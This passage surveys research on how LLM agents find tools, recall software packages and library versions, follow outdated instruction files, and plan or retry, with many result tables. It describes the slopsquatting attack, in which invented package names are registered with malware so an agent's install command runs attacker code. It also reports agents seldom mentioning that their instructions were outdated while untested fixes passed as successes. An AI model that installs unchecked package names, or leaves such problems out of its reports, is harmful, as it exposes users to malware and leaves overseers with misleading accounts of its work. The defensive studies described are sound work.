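The top four results are three flight tools and a hotel tool. Once the first flight tool is in the set, the other two add almost nothing, but the search scores each tool without considering which ones it has already picked.

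Their method, HYSET, scores whole sets instead. For a request x and a candidate set E of m tools,

F(x, E) = F_set(E) + F_align(x, E), with F_set(E) = Σ_{a<b} z_aᵀ M_m z_b.

F_align measures how well the set fits the request. F_set adds up a score for every pair of tools a and b in the set, using a learned vector z for each tool. The matrix M_m depends on the size of the set, because tools combine differently in small and large tasks. For example, weather and currency tools appear together in 0.4 per cent of ToolBench's two-tool sets but in 23 per cent of its four-tool sets.

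A catalogue of 13,860 APIs contains about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible sets of five, too many to score. HYSET therefore shortlists 20 tools (15 that match the request and five that go well with those) and scores all 21,699 sets of up to five tools from that list. This takes about 12 milliseconds.

On 600 test requests, HYSET's top five results included every tool needed 77.6 per cent of the time, against 70.0 per cent for the best rival. Without F_set, this fell to 67.4 per cent, which is good evidence that scoring tools together helps. The gain in finished tasks was smaller. As judged by GPT-4, an agent solved 69.7 per cent of requests with HYSET's sets and 66.9 per cent with the same rival's, after Hong and colleagues improved that rival with the training feedback HYSET had received.

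These scores are far higher than those in the Apple study, although both used ToolBench. Hong and colleagues trained their method on requests for the same APIs, and used a cleaned catalogue and requests that needed at most five APIs each. The Apple researchers used a general embedding model on a much larger catalogue. The results therefore don't show that set-level search is several times better. A firm with a new catalogue would also start without the thousands of labelled requests that ToolBench provides.

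### What a complete set costs

Shuyang Zhang (2026), in *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, compared several kinds of search on the same tasks. In a first analysis of ToolRet, a standard embedding search with ten results found every tool needed for 51 per cent of requests. That average is raised by requests that need only one tool, which make up more than half of ToolRet. The search found the tool for 67 per cent of those, but it found the full set for only 43 per cent of requests that need two tools, 17 per cent of those that need three, and 13 per cent of those that need four or more.

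Using a model to split the request before searching worked better than plain search when a request needed several tools, as in the Apple study. When a request needed only one tool, the two methods did about equally well, whereas plain search had done better in the Apple study. The results may differ because splitting a request keeps more of the user's own words than inventing a function name does.

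Zhang ran the main comparison on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps with 456 APIs, and MCP-Bench, which has 257 tools on real MCP servers. The AppWorld requests typically needed six APIs, including those that supply inputs for others, such as a login API. Each method could return up to 16 tools.

| Method | How it searches | Model calls per request | Complete, AppWorld | Complete, MCP-Bench |
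|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Shared words | 0 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Embedding search (bge) | Similar meaning | 0 | 2.0% | 27.2% |
| Decomposition | Separate search for each part of the request | 1 | 3.5% | 35.9% |
| MCP-Zero | Server first, then tool | 1 | 0% | 24.3% |
| Graph-of-Skills | Links between tools that feed each other | 0 | 9.6% | 24.3% |
| AnyTool | A model browses the catalogue | 31–38 | 30.1% | 39.8% |
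| COLT | Trained on requests for this catalogue | 0 | 32.8% | 58.3% |

Only two methods, COLT and AnyTool, completed more than a tenth of the AppWorld requests. COLT needed 75 to 90 labelled requests for training. AnyTool needed no training, but took about five minutes and used 90,000 to 100,000 tokens per request. The complete AppWorld catalogue is 64,874 tokens long and fits in the model's context. Loading all of it could therefore use fewer tokens than AnyTool's search for a single short task, but the agent would process those tokens again at every step.

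Zhang also ran a simplified version of HYSET, which completed none of the AppWorld requests and 3.9 per cent of the MCP-Bench tasks. This version lacked the original's training feedback and had far fewer labelled requests than ToolBench offers, so this is not a fair test of the full method. The result does suggest that set-level methods can fail badly when they have little to learn from.

The two best methods, COLT and AnyTool, failed in different ways. On AppWorld, 58 per cent of the APIs that COLT missed were in positions 17 to 50 of its ranking, so a longer list would have included them. AnyTool tended to find the API named in the request and stop before finding the other APIs that supply that API's inputs. This was the main cause of 162 of AnyTool's 241 incomplete results.

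Zhang then gave COLT's 16 results to an agent on 60 AppWorld tasks. The agent succeeded on all 21 tasks where the results included every API it needed, but on only 2 of the other 39. Given the correct APIs, the same agent succeeded on 26 of those 39, so missing tools, rather than harder tasks, caused most of the failures. Many agents in current products can search again when they notice that a tool is missing, but this one could not.

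### Agents that search more than once

Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, tested agents that could search whenever they chose. They wanted real tasks and tools that would keep working, because language models had written ToolBench's requests and more than half of its APIs had since disappeared. Students wrote and checked 95 everyday tasks, such as analysing a spreadsheet or looking for tickets, for a catalogue of 527 tools on 70 MCP servers. At each step the agent could search, use a tool or answer, and each search returned five tools. These are some of the results, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

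| Model | Searches per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 78.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.35 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 | 2.91 | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.64 | 38.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.35 | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.19 | 30.5% |

Models that searched more tended to complete more tasks, but GPT-5 searched about as often as Claude Sonnet 4 and completed far fewer. Mo and colleagues attribute nearly half of all failures to retrieval. The language model that judged the tasks agreed with people only about four times in five, so the gap of eight tasks between the two Claude models is weak evidence that one is better than the other.

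In *Tool-to-Agent Retrieval*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2025) used the same tasks to test the search alone. They searched separately for each step of a task and checked whether the right servers were among the top five results. Recall was 0.20 for BM25, 0.70 for MCP-Zero's method and 0.83 for their own method, which searches descriptions of servers and individual tools together. After finding the right server, the agent still has to find the right tool on it.

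In *MCP-Zero* (Fei, 2025), the model decides when it needs a tool and writes a structured request for the missing capability. The search narrows the catalogue to a few servers and then to tools on them, and the model can ask again as the task develops. MCP-Zero's poor result in Zhang's comparison comes from a single round of requests, without the repetition the design relies on. On AppWorld, the model usually asked for only one tool and the method returned at most 12 APIs for any task, so its list was often too short to be complete.

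ToolQP trains a model to do the repeated searching (Fang and Glass, 2026, *Beyond Single-Shot*). The model divides a request into sub-goals and searches for each one, reading the results and may reword a query before it moves on. In one example, it finds all three needed tools with two sub-goals, while an older method writes three queries, two of which return nothing relevant. ToolQP also does not rank a tool higher just because it turned up in several searches. Otherwise, tools found for a sub-goal that took two attempts could crowd out those found for the others.

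Further evidence that the agent's own queries matter comes from Arcade.dev, which sells tool search for business agents. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) report that their product's top ten results included every tool needed for 45.2 per cent of ToolRet's requests, against 28.8 per cent for BM25. They then had OpenAI's coding agent Codex run multi-step office tasks. In 304 of 327 sessions, the first search returned every tool the task required. The remaining sessions lacked 24 required tool calls, and the company attributes only one of these to its ranking. In most of the other cases, the agent had not asked for what it needed.

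The 93 per cent success rate comes from a catalogue of 100 tools, not the company's full 8,200. The researchers had to use a small catalogue because they compared the search with a fixed list, and a list of all 8,200 tools would not have fitted into the context. The agent completed almost the same number of sessions with the search (276) as with the fixed list (273).

The search reduced input tokens by 17 per cent overall with Codex. Tasks with one search typically used 28 per cent less input than with the fixed list, but tasks with three searches used 32 per cent more, because every search adds a turn in which the model processes the conversation again. With a second agent, Claude Code, input fell by 40 per cent, but the product also kept large tool results out of the context in those runs, so the saving did not come from the search alone. For short tasks with 8 to 37 tools, searching increased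 input by 22 per cent. Partee and colleagues estimate that a fixed list uses fewer tokens below about 25 to 28 tools.

An agent that can search repeatedly can also try a tool before relying on it. In *AgentSearchBench*, Wu, Mammadli and colleagues (2026) studied the related problem of choosing among nearly 10,000 ready-made agents. They ran the likely candidates on each task instead of trusting their descriptions, and found that the agents whose descriptions best matched a task often did not perform best. A few short trial runs substantially improved the ranking of candidates.

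### Catalogues that change

The search experiments so far use fixed catalogues, but real tools change often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5 per cent of the original tools and removed 22.1 per cent. They also contacted a separate group of remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7 per cent at the start to 52.0 per cent by the twelfth week.

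To measure the effect on agents, they took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model modify the code in several rounds, using kinds of change they had seen in real updates. The model was supposed to preserve what the tools could already do. Twelve models then attempted 201 tasks with the original and the changed servers, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. These are the scores for five of them:

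| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The three strongest models performed almost equally well at first, but Claude Opus 4.6's performance fell much less than that of the other two. Adding tools and rewriting descriptions reduced performance the most, while removing tools or parameters had little effect. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about 35 per cent in the three strongest models, but these models did not choose wrong tools significantly more often.

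In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original ticket tool accepted city names and returned every train between the two cities. After the change, its description mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched for trains between one station in each city, and missed the trains that used other stations. Its score fell from 10 to 5, although searching by city name would still have worked.

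Liu and colleagues interpret the losses as a failure to adapt. However, every run started with the current definitions, so the agents had no old routine to unlearn within the task. The researchers had also written and selected the tasks to suit the original servers, so almost any change to the servers could make them fit the tasks less well. In a check with real versions, scores fell by 4 to 12 per cent when the researchers replaced the current servers with older ones. This supports the explanation based on fit, since the losses don't depend on tools getting newer.

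MCPEvol-Bench gives the agent a fixed group of servers for each task, so it tests how well the agent uses changed tools but not how well it finds them. Changes to the catalogue also affect the search. An embedding search compares requests with precomputed vectors of tool descriptions, so if a developer rewrites a description, for honest or hostile reasons, the old vector no longer matches it. Partee and colleagues say their catalogue can change daily. Methods that learn from labelled requests must also handle tools they have never seen. When Hong and colleagues tested HYSET on tools withheld from its training, completeness fell from 77.6 to 70.7 per cent.

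## Experiments on choosing and using software libraries

Once an agent has loaded a tool, the tool's definition is in its context, but the model writes most library calls from memory. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) note in *LibEvoBench* that an agent can write hundreds of these calls in a single pass, and that it looks something up only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge.

Memory fails here for two reasons. Libraries change after a model's training ends, and the training data already mix code for many versions of the same library. A model also builds names out of familiar parts, so it can write one that looks right but belongs to nothing. In the invoice run, this could lead to three errors:

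| Error | Example | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| The package does not exist | Installing `pagetext-tables` | An error, or whatever an attacker has published under that name |
| The function never existed | Calling `pagetext.get_invoice` | An error when the line runs |
| The function has gone or changed | Calling `pagetext.read_table` in version 4 | An error if it has gone, but perhaps only a wrong result if it has changed |

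### Packages that do not exist

To measure the first error, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put 39,969 programming questions to each of five models in April 2026. About half of the questions came from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, and a language model had written the rest. Churilov collected the package names from the install commands and import statements in 199,840 answers and looked them up in the live PyPI and npm registries. A name counted as invented if no such package existed when the model wrote it. These are the invented shares of all package mentions:

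| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.1% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6% | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.0% | 2.7% | 5.0% |

All five models invented the same 104 names. More than half of these are one character away from the name of a real package.

The figures come from the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026. Earlier versions gave higher figures, with rates of 4.6 to 6.1 per cent and 127 shared names, largely because they counted some correct code as wrong. A Python package's install name can differ from its import name. For example, `import cv2` is correct, although the package is called `opencv-python`.

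Spracklen and colleagues had asked 16 models the same questions in 2024. Commercial models invented 5.2 per cent of the packages they mentioned and open models 21.7 per cent. GPT-4 Turbo did best, at 3.6 per cent. The best models have therefore hardly improved in two years. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, did as well as the commercial ones, but Churilov doesn't extend that result to the smaller open models that many people run on their own machines. The questions have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make them seem to invent fewer packages than they normally do.

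The models in Churilov's study answered each question once and could not look anything up. The study therefore tests their recall, and agents that can search might not make these errors at all. The results apply most directly to an agent that types an install command without searching first.

The rate also depends on the questions. In Churilov's data, questions written by a language model led to about twice as many invented names as those from Stack Overflow. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, found almost no invented packages when they gave six models ordinary programming tasks from a public benchmark. Invented names appeared mainly when the questions were about obscure or made-up libraries.

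### How attackers use invented names

An invented package name normally makes the installation fail, which wastes a step. It becomes dangerous if somebody publishes a package under that name. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone asks a model many programming questions, collects the package names it invents, and uploads malicious packages under them. When the model later invents the same name for another user, the install command succeeds and the attacker's code runs on that user's machine. Uploading is free, and Churilov spent about $1,160 on all the queries in the study. A malicious package under a name that all five models invent could reach users of four companies' models at once.

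Attackers cannot register some of the names, because PyPI blocks certain names and four of the 104 begin with a prefix that only one organisation can use on npm.

Churilov sent the list of shared invented names privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a security company, but the next day published it by mistake in the study's public code repository, where it stayed for six months. In that time, people registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, or about 1 per cent of each group. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a rise from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent or more.

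At least one of the 25 new packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of most of the others, and researchers sometimes register such names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware. Slopsquatting therefore looks like a real but so far uncommon attack, though these numbers don't measure how many agents or people installed a malicious package.

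### Checking names against a registry

A registry is a finite list, so software can check whether a name is on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PackMonitor*, do this while the model is writing. A model produces a name token by token, choosing each token t with a probability p(t). When the model begins an install command, PackMonitor works out the set A of tokens that could still lead to a name on the list, and changes the probabilities to

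p′(t) = p(t) / Σ_{u∈A} p(u) if t is in A, and p′(t) = 0 otherwise.

One invented package name in their paper is `google-protobuf`, for a data format called Protocol Buffers. The correct name is `protobuf`. Suppose a model has written `google-` and gives "protobuf" a probability of 0.7, "cloud" 0.2 and "auth" 0.1. No listed name starts with `google-protobuf`, so "protobuf" drops to 0 and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The model can no longer invent a package, but because it has already written `google-`, it will name a real one that does a different job.

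In tests with five models, PackMonitor reduced invented names in install commands to zero and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds to each answer. Other methods leave many errors. Liu and colleagues cite results for older models in which adding valid package names to the context reduced the rate of invented names from 16.1 to 12.2 per cent, and asking a model to check its own answer reduced it from 26.3 to 25.5 per cent. PackMonitor has to run inside the software that generates the text, so a firm that rents a model over the internet cannot add it. The firm's harness could instead look up each name before it runs an install command.

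Both kinds of check stop working once an attacker has registered the name, because the malicious package is then on the list. Hillah and colleagues therefore also look at the package's record, including its age, number of releases and named author. On 1,734 pieces of generated code, this produced ten warnings that a plain registry check would not have raised. All ten came from two packages, both of which may be harmless new projects. The detector gives them only about a 30 per cent chance of being a problem, so such a warning is a reason for a person to look at the package but not enough to justify blocking it.

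Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a similar check into an agent that tries again when it finds a suspicious name. They tested a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 300 requests, about a third of which they wrote to provoke invented names. The first attempt was clean in 186 cases, a retry fixed 28 more, and a larger model from the same family fixed another 14, bringing the share of clean results to 76 per cent. The larger model failed on about 84 per cent of the requests passed to it, which suggests that related models share many of these errors.

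Raj and Sahu's detector flagged 179 names, half of which already existed on PyPI. They describe these existing packages as squats and low-quality lookalikes, but some are harmless, such as `skimage`, the import name of a well-known image library. Their classifier relied mostly on the number of maintainers and whether the package had a link to GitHub, and an attacker can control both.

PackMonitor also accepts a shorter list, such as the packages a firm has approved. That would keep out newly registered malicious names, but it would also block useful new packages until somebody adds them.

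### Code for a particular version

*GitChameleon* (2024) tested whether models can write code for a given version of a library, using 116 Python problems. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 328 problems on 26 libraries. Each problem specifies a version, and hidden tests run the model's code with that exact version installed. One problem is to make a chart with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn. GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with the parameter `bw`, but that version requires `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`.

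The library versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had probably seen them in training. The difficulty was using the right version. The leading models of early 2025 solved 48 to 51 per cent of the problems, even though every prompt stated which version to use.

Cipollone and colleagues tested newer models on PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, three Python libraries for scientific and numerical work, across 29 versions. They compared stable functions, which stayed the same in every version covered, with evolving ones, which developers added, removed or changed. The scores average four measures of whether a model picked the right function and parameters:

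| Model | Stable functions | Evolving functions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 |

Stating the version in the prompt did not improve the models' choice of function. Letting three of the models reason before answering raised their scores on PyTorch, but the gap between stable and evolving functions still widened with newer versions.

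When the models chose the wrong function, they tended to choose a common one that exists in most versions of the library, and hardly ever one from another version. Outdated knowledge showed up in the parameters when models had to write out a function's full parameter list from memory. Generally, 6 to 14 per cent of what they wrote belonged to another version.

Cipollone and colleagues argue that this matters for agents because code that uses a familiar but unsuitable function often runs without an error, so nothing prompts the agent to check the documentation. They did not test this argument, since their models had no tools.

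Some newer tests are better suited to agents that search. For *Generative Compilation* (2026), researchers chose popular packages for the language Rust that had changed in the previous six months and built 30 small projects that need the changed functions. A model cannot have learned these changes in training. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) runs the same tasks under an old and a new version, so code that works only with the new version fails under the old one.

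### Adding documentation, error messages and web search

Misra and colleagues also tested several kinds of help. In one experiment, an embedding search chose three pages from a collection of 536 pages of documentation and added them to the prompt. In another, the model saw the error from one visible test and could correct its answer. These are the shares of problems solved:

| Model | No help | With documentation | With a test error |
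|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Documentation helped all five models, although the search found only about half of the pages needed for the problems. Every page in the collection was relevant to at least one problem, so a search of the open web would return more unrelated pages.

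The test error helped more than documentation did, but the comparison favours the test error. Documentation could spoil an answer that would otherwise have been right, whereas the test error was used only to retry answers that had already failed. The visible test also revealed part of what the hidden tests would check.

Cipollone and colleagues report that documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points in their tests too. But they gave the model a description of the exact function it needed, with only the name removed. The description may have raised accuracy partly by making the task clearer. An agent would also have to find the description first.

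Web search gave mixed results. Misra and colleagues built agents that could use one of three search services, with or without a sandbox for running code. GPT-4o solved 49.1 per cent of the problems with no tools, 24 to 34 per cent as an agent with web search alone, and 33 to 50 per cent as an agent with search and a sandbox. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 45.1 per cent with no tools and stayed within five percentage points of that in every setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 40 to 44 per cent with search alone and 51 to 55 per cent with search and a sandbox.

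One result suggests that misleading web pages did not cause GPT-4o's drop. The agent without a sandbox called all the expected functions in 43 to 47 per cent of its answers, about as often as GPT-4o did with no tools. Its answers must have failed for other reasons, perhaps because the agent software changed how the model wrote them. The Gorilla experiment is still clearer evidence that search can do harm, because a model that relied on a keyword search did far worse than one without search.

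*Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compares old and new versions of skills on 80 tasks. Each new version added a rule that names something specific in the repository, such as a command or a file. Across four agents, the share of runs in which the agent took the required action was 23 percentage points higher with the new version. In 57 of the tasks, the old version did not contain the required name. Agents with the old version still saw the name in the output of their own commands, such as a list of files, in 42 to 50 per cent of runs, but they often didn't use it.

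### When the instructions are out of date

Like other documentation, instruction files such as AGENTS.md go out of date. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found possibly outdated code references in the instruction files of 23 per cent of 356 repositories.

For their own experiment, they took one outdated line from each of three real projects. One line gave a test command for a folder that had moved, one gave the old location of a file, and one told agents to add new components in a folder that no longer existed. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, both running in Claude Code, then fixed 22 small bugs. The researchers left the line as it was, corrected it or removed it, and repeated every combination five to seven times, for 732 runs. These are the runs in which the agent used the old path:

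| Outdated line | Left as it was | Corrected | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test command | 78 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 1 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | 55 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Location of a file | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 | 0 of 84 |

The agents used an outdated line when the task led them to it. They ended every fix for the first project by running the tests, but no task needed the file in the third row. Removing the line did not always help, because some agents guessed the old folder from how the code was organised.

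The agents fixed almost every bug in all three conditions, so an evaluation that counted only finished tasks would have shown no problem. Sonnet typically made 7.8 tool calls per task with the outdated test command, compared with 5.8 with the corrected one. This difference is tentative because it is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

The effect on checking is more worrying. The outdated command found no tests to run and ended with an error, but the harness recorded a success. This happened because the agents had passed the command's output through a second program that shows only the first or last few lines, and the shell reports only whether the last program succeeded. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the fix ran no tests. The agents usually read the output and tried again, but a harness that relied on the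 reported status would have accepted an untested fix.

No agent corrected an instruction file in any of the 732 runs. The agent mentioned the mismatch in its final message in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path. The bookkeeper's firm could therefore have an outdated line in AGENTS.md for months while every task appeared to succeed.

A bad rule about how to write code may go unnoticed, whereas an outdated path makes a command fail. Mehtiyev and colleagues describe an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents always chose the better way to write the code when a written standard recommended it, 33 per cent of the time when there was no standard, and never when the standard recommended the worse way.

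### Libraries written by agents for agents

Agents increasingly use code that other agents wrote. To test how well this works, Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, asked agents to design libraries for 15 purposes, such as reading the options of a command-line program. Three cheaper models then used each library to solve a total of 242 programming problems. The researchers scored each solution as

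score = 100 · q² · ρ

where q is the share of tests passed and ρ is a measure of simplicity. It compares the solution's length and complexity with an expert's solution, so a program twice as long and complex as the expert's has a ρ of 0.5. If it passes 80 per cent of its tests, its score is 100 · 0.64 · 0.5, or 32. These are the averages for four of the setups:

| Library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per problem |
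|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Existing library written by people | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| None | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| Designed by DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

The libraries made almost no difference to how many tests the solutions passed. The researchers chose problems that an agent can solve without a library, so this result doesn't apply to work that depends on one. A good library made the solutions shorter and simpler, but the agents used more tokens because they had to read the library. The best agent-written libraries matched or slightly beat the human-written ones, though in 11 of the 15 cases the designs largely copied those of existing libraries.

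Even with a good library, the agents often wrote code for things it already provided, and how much they did so depended on their instructions. The standard prompt told them to read the documentation and keep their own code thin. When a shorter prompt told GPT-5.6 Luna only to use the library and write little code, it never opened the library in 24 per cent of attempts. It also never saw 36 per cent of the library functions and other named parts that the expert solutions used, compared with 5 per cent under the standard prompt.

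Orlanski and colleagues say this happened because Luna searched the library's files for function names it already expected to find, so it missed the functions it did not remember.

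## Experiments on planning, retrying and changing approach

An agent can write a complete plan before it acts, decide each step as it goes, or begin with a plan and revise it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the usual trade-off. An agent that decides step by step, as ReAct does, can adapt immediately to an unexpected result but is prone to short-term thinking and can get stuck repeating a failed action. An agent with a fixed plan keeps following it even if the first results suggest the plan was wrong.

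### Planning first or deciding step by step

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs while keeping the model the same. It tested three open models on household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), tasks on simulated websites (WebArena), web navigation (Mind2Web) and bug fixes in real Python projects (SWE-bench Verified).

Each model worked in six modes. In two of them it acted step by step, either with no plan or with its own plan added to the context. In the other four, the harness enforced the plan's structure. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs:

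| Mode | ALFWorld | WebArena | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 45.5% | 38.4% |
| Plan in the context only | 48.0% | 47.2% | 36.0% |
| Fixed plan, never changed | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Plan revised as results come in | 63.3% | 38.9% | 39.5% |
| Subgoals handed to separate workers | 84.0% | 53.7% | 44.2% |
| Several plans carried out, best run chosen | 91.8% | 58.0% | 40.0% |

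Simply adding a plan to the context made little difference. Across the twelve combinations of model and test set, it raised success in six and lowered it in six, never by more than 4.4 points. One reason is that the agents often didn't follow their plans. Outside WebArena, they carried out the planned steps in order in only 12 to 45 per cent of runs, and less often when the plan was longer. These percentages are rough, because the matching program that produced them agreed only weakly with two human annotators, who also agreed only weakly with each other.

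Revising the plan did not reliably beat sticking to it. On ALFWorld, all three models did better when they could revise the plan, perhaps because objects in the house are often not where the agent expects. On SWE-bench Verified, two of the three did better with a fixed plan, by 6 and 8 points.

The mode with several plans had an advantage because the agent got several full runs at each task. Oota and colleagues therefore checked how much repetition alone would achieve. On ALFWorld, the three models solved 90, 84 and 78 per cent of tasks when a task counted as solved if the fixed, revised or subgoal mode solved it. Retrying the subgoal mode alone three times gave 96, 90 and 81 per cent. For these agents, repeating one good method worked at least as well as switching between methods.

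In 11 of the 12 combinations, letting the model choose its own mode also did worse than using the single best mode for every task, although nobody could have known which mode was best before seeing the results. A second model graded the ALFWorld plans, and the correlation between its grades and success never exceeded 0.18. If people judge plans no better than that model did, a convincing plan in a coding agent's plan mode is weak evidence that the agent will finish the task.

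### The dispute over whether models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has long argued that language models cannot plan without outside help. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) note that a model takes the same time to produce each token, however hard the problem is. They conclude that the model cannot be working through the problem and is instead retrieving something similar from its training data. If they are right, changing the names in a problem should make a model perform much worse, even though the logic stays the same. A model should also be no better at checking plans than at making them, because checking is only easier for a system that reasons.

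The group's PlanBench test supports the first prediction. In its Blocksworld problems, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems with the names disguised. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave these results for 600 problems with three to five blocks:

| System | Solved, plain | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
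| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 600 | 600 |

Even when the prompt explained how to translate the disguised names back, GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent.

For the second prediction, the group asked GPT-4 to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points had the same colour. The model was as bad at checking colourings as at producing them. Letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it failed to recognise some correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

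Kambhampati and colleagues therefore propose LLM-Modulo, in which the model suggests a plan, outside programs check it, and the model uses their criticism to try again. If the checking programs never pass a bad plan, every plan that comes out is correct, though the model may never suggest a good one. The researchers also discount some earlier successes, such as Reflexion's strong results in a household game, because, they argue, an agent in that game can usually recover from a wrong move.

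o1-preview's result in the table was the first serious challenge to the argument. OpenAI had trained this model to reason at length before answering, and it solved more than half of the disguised problems. Valmeekam and colleagues found that its ability was still fragile, as it solved only 23.6 per cent of 110 plain problems that needed at least 20 steps. It recognised 27 of 100 impossible problems as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. It also cost $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward solved each one on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the group accepted that reasoning models are much better at generating plans, but still make mistakes and benefit from an outside checker.

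Newer models have surpassed most of these results. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

| System | Solved, plain | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
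| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems when the names were disguised. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the puzzle behind the disguise in four of the domains, so memory may have helped there. But in the four domains it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer in total. It did much worse than the classical planner in some domains. For example, it solved 16 of the 45 problems about planetary rovers, while the planner solved 31. Classical planners are also still far cheaper to run.

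Some models now gain much more than others from outside planning software. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) tested models with and without a pipeline built around a formal planning language. On four PlanBench datasets, the pipeline raised GPT-5-mini's average score from 76.6 to 91.6 per cent and helped GPT-5.4 considerably. It made almost no difference to Gemini-3-flash, which averaged about 97 per cent either way.

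The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, at least for puzzles with fully stated rules. There is still a good case for using an outside checker, because Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems and a model cannot guarantee that a particular plan is valid. Most agents also don't know all the rules in advance. In the invoice run, the agent could not have found out by planning that `read_table` no longer existed. It had to run the code and react to the error.

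### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.3, this is 30 per cent for one attempt and 83 per cent for five. But a success is only useful if something recognises it. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also wrongly passes a share f of the bad ones, and the agent stops at the first answer that passes. An attempt is then rejected with probability

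r = (1 − p)(1 − f).

The agent reaches attempt number i only if the checker rejected all the earlier ones, which has probability r^(i−1). Adding up over k attempts gives

correct answer accepted = p(1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

wrong answer accepted = (1 − p)f(1 − r^k) / (1 − r).

With p = 0.3 and f = 0.1, r is 0.63:

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Nothing accepted |
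|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 7% | 63% |
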